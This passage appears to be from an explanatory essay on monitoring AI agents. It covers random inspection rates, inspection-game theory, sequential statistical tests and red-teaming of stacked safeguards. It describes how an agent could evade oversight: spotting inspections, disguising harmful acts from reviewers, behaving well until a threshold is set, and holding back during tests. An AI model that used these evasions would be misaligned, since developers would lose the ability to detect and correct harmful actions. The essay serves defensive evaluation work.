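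Auditors often give larger sums a higher chance of being sampled, and a developer could similarly inspect riskier actions more often. Suppose 1,000 of an agent's 10,000 actions can change a live system. Inspecting half of those and about one in 18 of the others takes no more work than inspecting 10% of everything. The chance of detecting a single harmful change to the live system rises from 9% to 45%, while the chance of detecting a single harmful action among the others falls from 9% to 5%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) cites arms control research with a similar result, that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable and that violators will also concentrate there.

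### When inspection stops being random

The calculation fails if the agent can recognise inspections in advance. Suppose it spots half of them and behaves well on those occasions. A harmful act at any other time then has only about a 4.7% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting at least one of ten such acts falls from 61% to 38%. If the agent spots every inspection, the reviewers will find nothing. The safest arrangement is to select actions for inspection after the agent has committed to them, using a machine it can't read.

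Avenhaus models ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. Passengers have no reason to prefer paying or dodging when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. If the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60, that chance would be 5%. At this balance point, income from fines just covers the cost of the inspectors. Munich's actual figures roughly matched the recommended rate of checks, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. He adds that inspectors don't allow enough for differences in how often, when and for how long passengers travel.

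A fixed quota of inspections creates another problem when the inspected party can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models this with an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover. Suppose there are ten periods and one visit, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from a successful one. As long as the visit is unused, the inspector's best plan is to make it with probability 1/11 in the first period, 1/10 in the second, and so on up to 1/3 in the ninth, and with certainty in the tenth. Under this plan, there is an 82% chance (9/11) that the visit comes before the last period. The inspected party can then violate safely in the periods that remain.

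A developer can avoid this by inspecting each action with an independent probability of 10%, regardless of how many inspections have already taken place. The average workload is the same, but the agent can never know that no inspections remain.

Von Stengel also proves that the inspector's best schedule depends only on the periods and visits left and the size of the penalty relative to the gain. Inspectors can therefore use it without knowing how many violations have gone undetected, which is the information they are least likely to have. This holds even if successive violations bring different rewards, as when someone steals nuclear material in stages and the last theft completes a bomb.

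An adversary can influence reviewers' ability to recognise harm more easily than it can influence the random selection. The figure of 61% for ten acts assumes that reviewers have an independent 90% chance of recognising each one. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the agent has found a disguise that always fools reviewers, and that otherwise they recognise every harmful act they inspect. The chance of detecting a single harmful act is still 9%, but the chance of detecting at least one of ten falls to 59%, and it cannot exceed 90% however many acts there are. A shared cause of failure limits the benefit of repeated inspections, just as it limits the benefit of extra safeguards. Using different kinds of reviewer may help, and so may hiding known harmful acts in the sample to measure how many reviewers miss.

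Detection is also different from deterrence, which depends on what the inspected party wants. Avenhaus shows that a violation doesn't pay if

chance of detection > gain / (gain + penalty)

With a 9% chance of detection, this holds only if the gain is less than about a tenth of the penalty. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the chance of detection has to exceed 91%. Von Stengel finds that an inspector can do better by committing publicly to a random schedule, because the inspected party then complies as long as visits remain. A developer could similarly announce the 10% rate while keeping the selections secret. But nobody knows how an AI system would weigh retraining or shutdown against what it hoped to gain, so estimates of deterrence are much less reliable than estimates of detection.

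Even perfectly random selection of actions to inspect gives limited protection against one decisive act. Inspecting 10% of actions leaves a 91% chance of missing it, and inspecting it afterward may be too late. If a single action could do most of the harm, the developer has to check every action of that kind before it takes effect.

### Tests that allow for adaptation

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. In ordinary tests, the developer can raise the chance of a false alarm by looking at results as they arrive and deciding whether to continue. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm at one planned look has about a 14% chance after five equally spaced looks, and 19% after ten. The party under test may also watch the results and change its behaviour in response.

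Some sequential tests remain valid under these conditions. They work like a series of fair bets. Suppose the developer wants to test the claim that, whatever has happened so far, the next action has at most a 1% chance of being harmful. The developer starts with a score of 1. After a harmful action, the score is multiplied by 5, and after a harmless one by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the true chance is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

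0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1

so the score doesn't grow on average. If the chance is lower, the score tends to shrink. A result known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 while the claim is true. The developer can check it after every action, stop at any time, and reject the claim if it reaches 20. Two harmful actions among the first seven would be enough, as would three among the first 47.

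The guarantee holds even if the agent changes its behaviour after every result and the developer chooses each test based on the last result, because each bet is fair given everything that came before it. Mathematicians call a score that can't be expected to rise a supermartingale. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses the same kind of score and still protects against false alarms when the claim takes this form. Its usual guarantees about how quickly it will detect a problem don't hold, because they assume a constant rate of harm.

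Random inspection fits this approach well. Each harmful act has a 9% chance of detection, even if the agent plans it with complete knowledge of past selections. The probability that the agent completes 32 harmful acts before reviewers detect one is therefore below 5%. This assumes that the agent can't predict the next selection or make the reviewers worse at recognising harm.

By contrast, many methods assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. One is conformal risk control, which uses past cases to set a safety threshold with a guaranteed average error. An adversary who behaves well until the developer has set the threshold breaks this assumption. *SAGE* suspends the conformal guarantee when the kind of cases arriving changes, until someone has checked it again.

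A valid sequential test can also support a narrow favourable conclusion. To test the claim that the chance of harm is at least 1% on every action, the developer can multiply the score by 1/0.99 after each harmless action and set it to zero after a harmful one. After 299 harmless actions in a row, the score passes 20 and the developer can reject the claim. But this shows only that the chance of harm was below 1% at some point during the test. A system that held back for all 299 actions would produce the same result, and the conclusion would still be correct, because it doesn't cover what the system does after the test.

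### Red-teaming the assembled system

Developers can find out what an attacker could do next by hiring people to attack the assembled system. This red-teaming measures joint failure directly, so it doesn't need an estimate of dependence. Testing safeguards one at a time can mislead. In one case, an attack beat six safeguards together in 57% of attempts, compared with the 47% expected from separate tests.

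Suppose ten skilled teams each spend 40 hours trying to get past every safeguard, and four succeed. The success rate for that amount of effort is 40%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 74%. The developer should report the rate together with the teams' hours, skills, tools and access to the system. An attacker with the same access and more time, skill or money can do everything these teams did and possibly more, so the rate is a lower bound on what that attacker could achieve. With only ten teams, 12% is a cautious value for that bound.

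This reasoning fails if the teams had advantages that real attackers lack. They might have seen the safeguards' source code, or the developer might have agreed not to close their accounts after failed attempts. Such help is useful for finding weaknesses, but the teams' success rate may then overestimate an outsider's. An AI model that plays the attacker in a red-team exercise may hold back, and its success rate would then underestimate even that model's ability.

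The results don't show how much more often a better attacker would succeed. If every hour had the same chance of success, teams with 400 hours would succeed 99% of the time. If the four successful teams knew a technique that the other six would never discover, the rate would stay at 40%. Recording when each team succeeded would help distinguish these cases. Successes spread evenly over the 40 hours suggest that more would follow, while four in the first morning and none afterwards suggest that extra time would add few. Littlewood and Strigini propose measuring security by the average time to the first successful intrusion. This suits the problem better than a success rate per attempt, because an attacker who has found a working method can often reuse it.

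If no team succeeds, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative about better attackers. The developer can still set an upper limit on the success rate of comparable teams. If ten teams try and all fail, the 95% upper limit is 26%.

Automated tests often use much less effort than this. An experiment in *SAGE* sent 84 test cases to each of ten AI models, with one answer per case and no tools or conversation history. The models rarely gave harmful help, but *SAGE* warns that the measured rates are "not an upper bound on operational assistance". An attacker can repeat a request, and one that works 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

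Red-team results also go out of date, and the reassuring ones, in which the attack failed, do so sooner. A successful attack remains evidence of a weakness until the developer changes the system, since better attackers can still use the old method. A failed attack loses its value as evidence when the system changes, but also when attackers improve, for instance because someone publishes a new technique or a more capable AI model becomes available to them.

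Changes to the system are easy to miss, as when Yang's provider switched models during his experiment. Repairs also need a new test, because attackers may find another route, as OpenAI's agents did after staff rebuilt the package server. *SAGE* proposes a signed release record that contains the test results, unresolved findings, access controls, approval and an expiry date. The record would be more useful if it also listed the model version, the safeguards' settings and how much effort went into the red-team results, so that a change in any of them prompted a new test.

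Choosing the expiry date takes some guesswork. If new methods of attack appear at random, once every six months on average, the chance that none has appeared is 61% after three months and 37% after six. A developer who wanted to keep that chance above 80% would have to repeat the exercise about every 40 days. But the six-month average is itself a frequency-based estimate. It counts only methods that somebody disclosed or used openly, and leaves out any that an attacker is saving for later.
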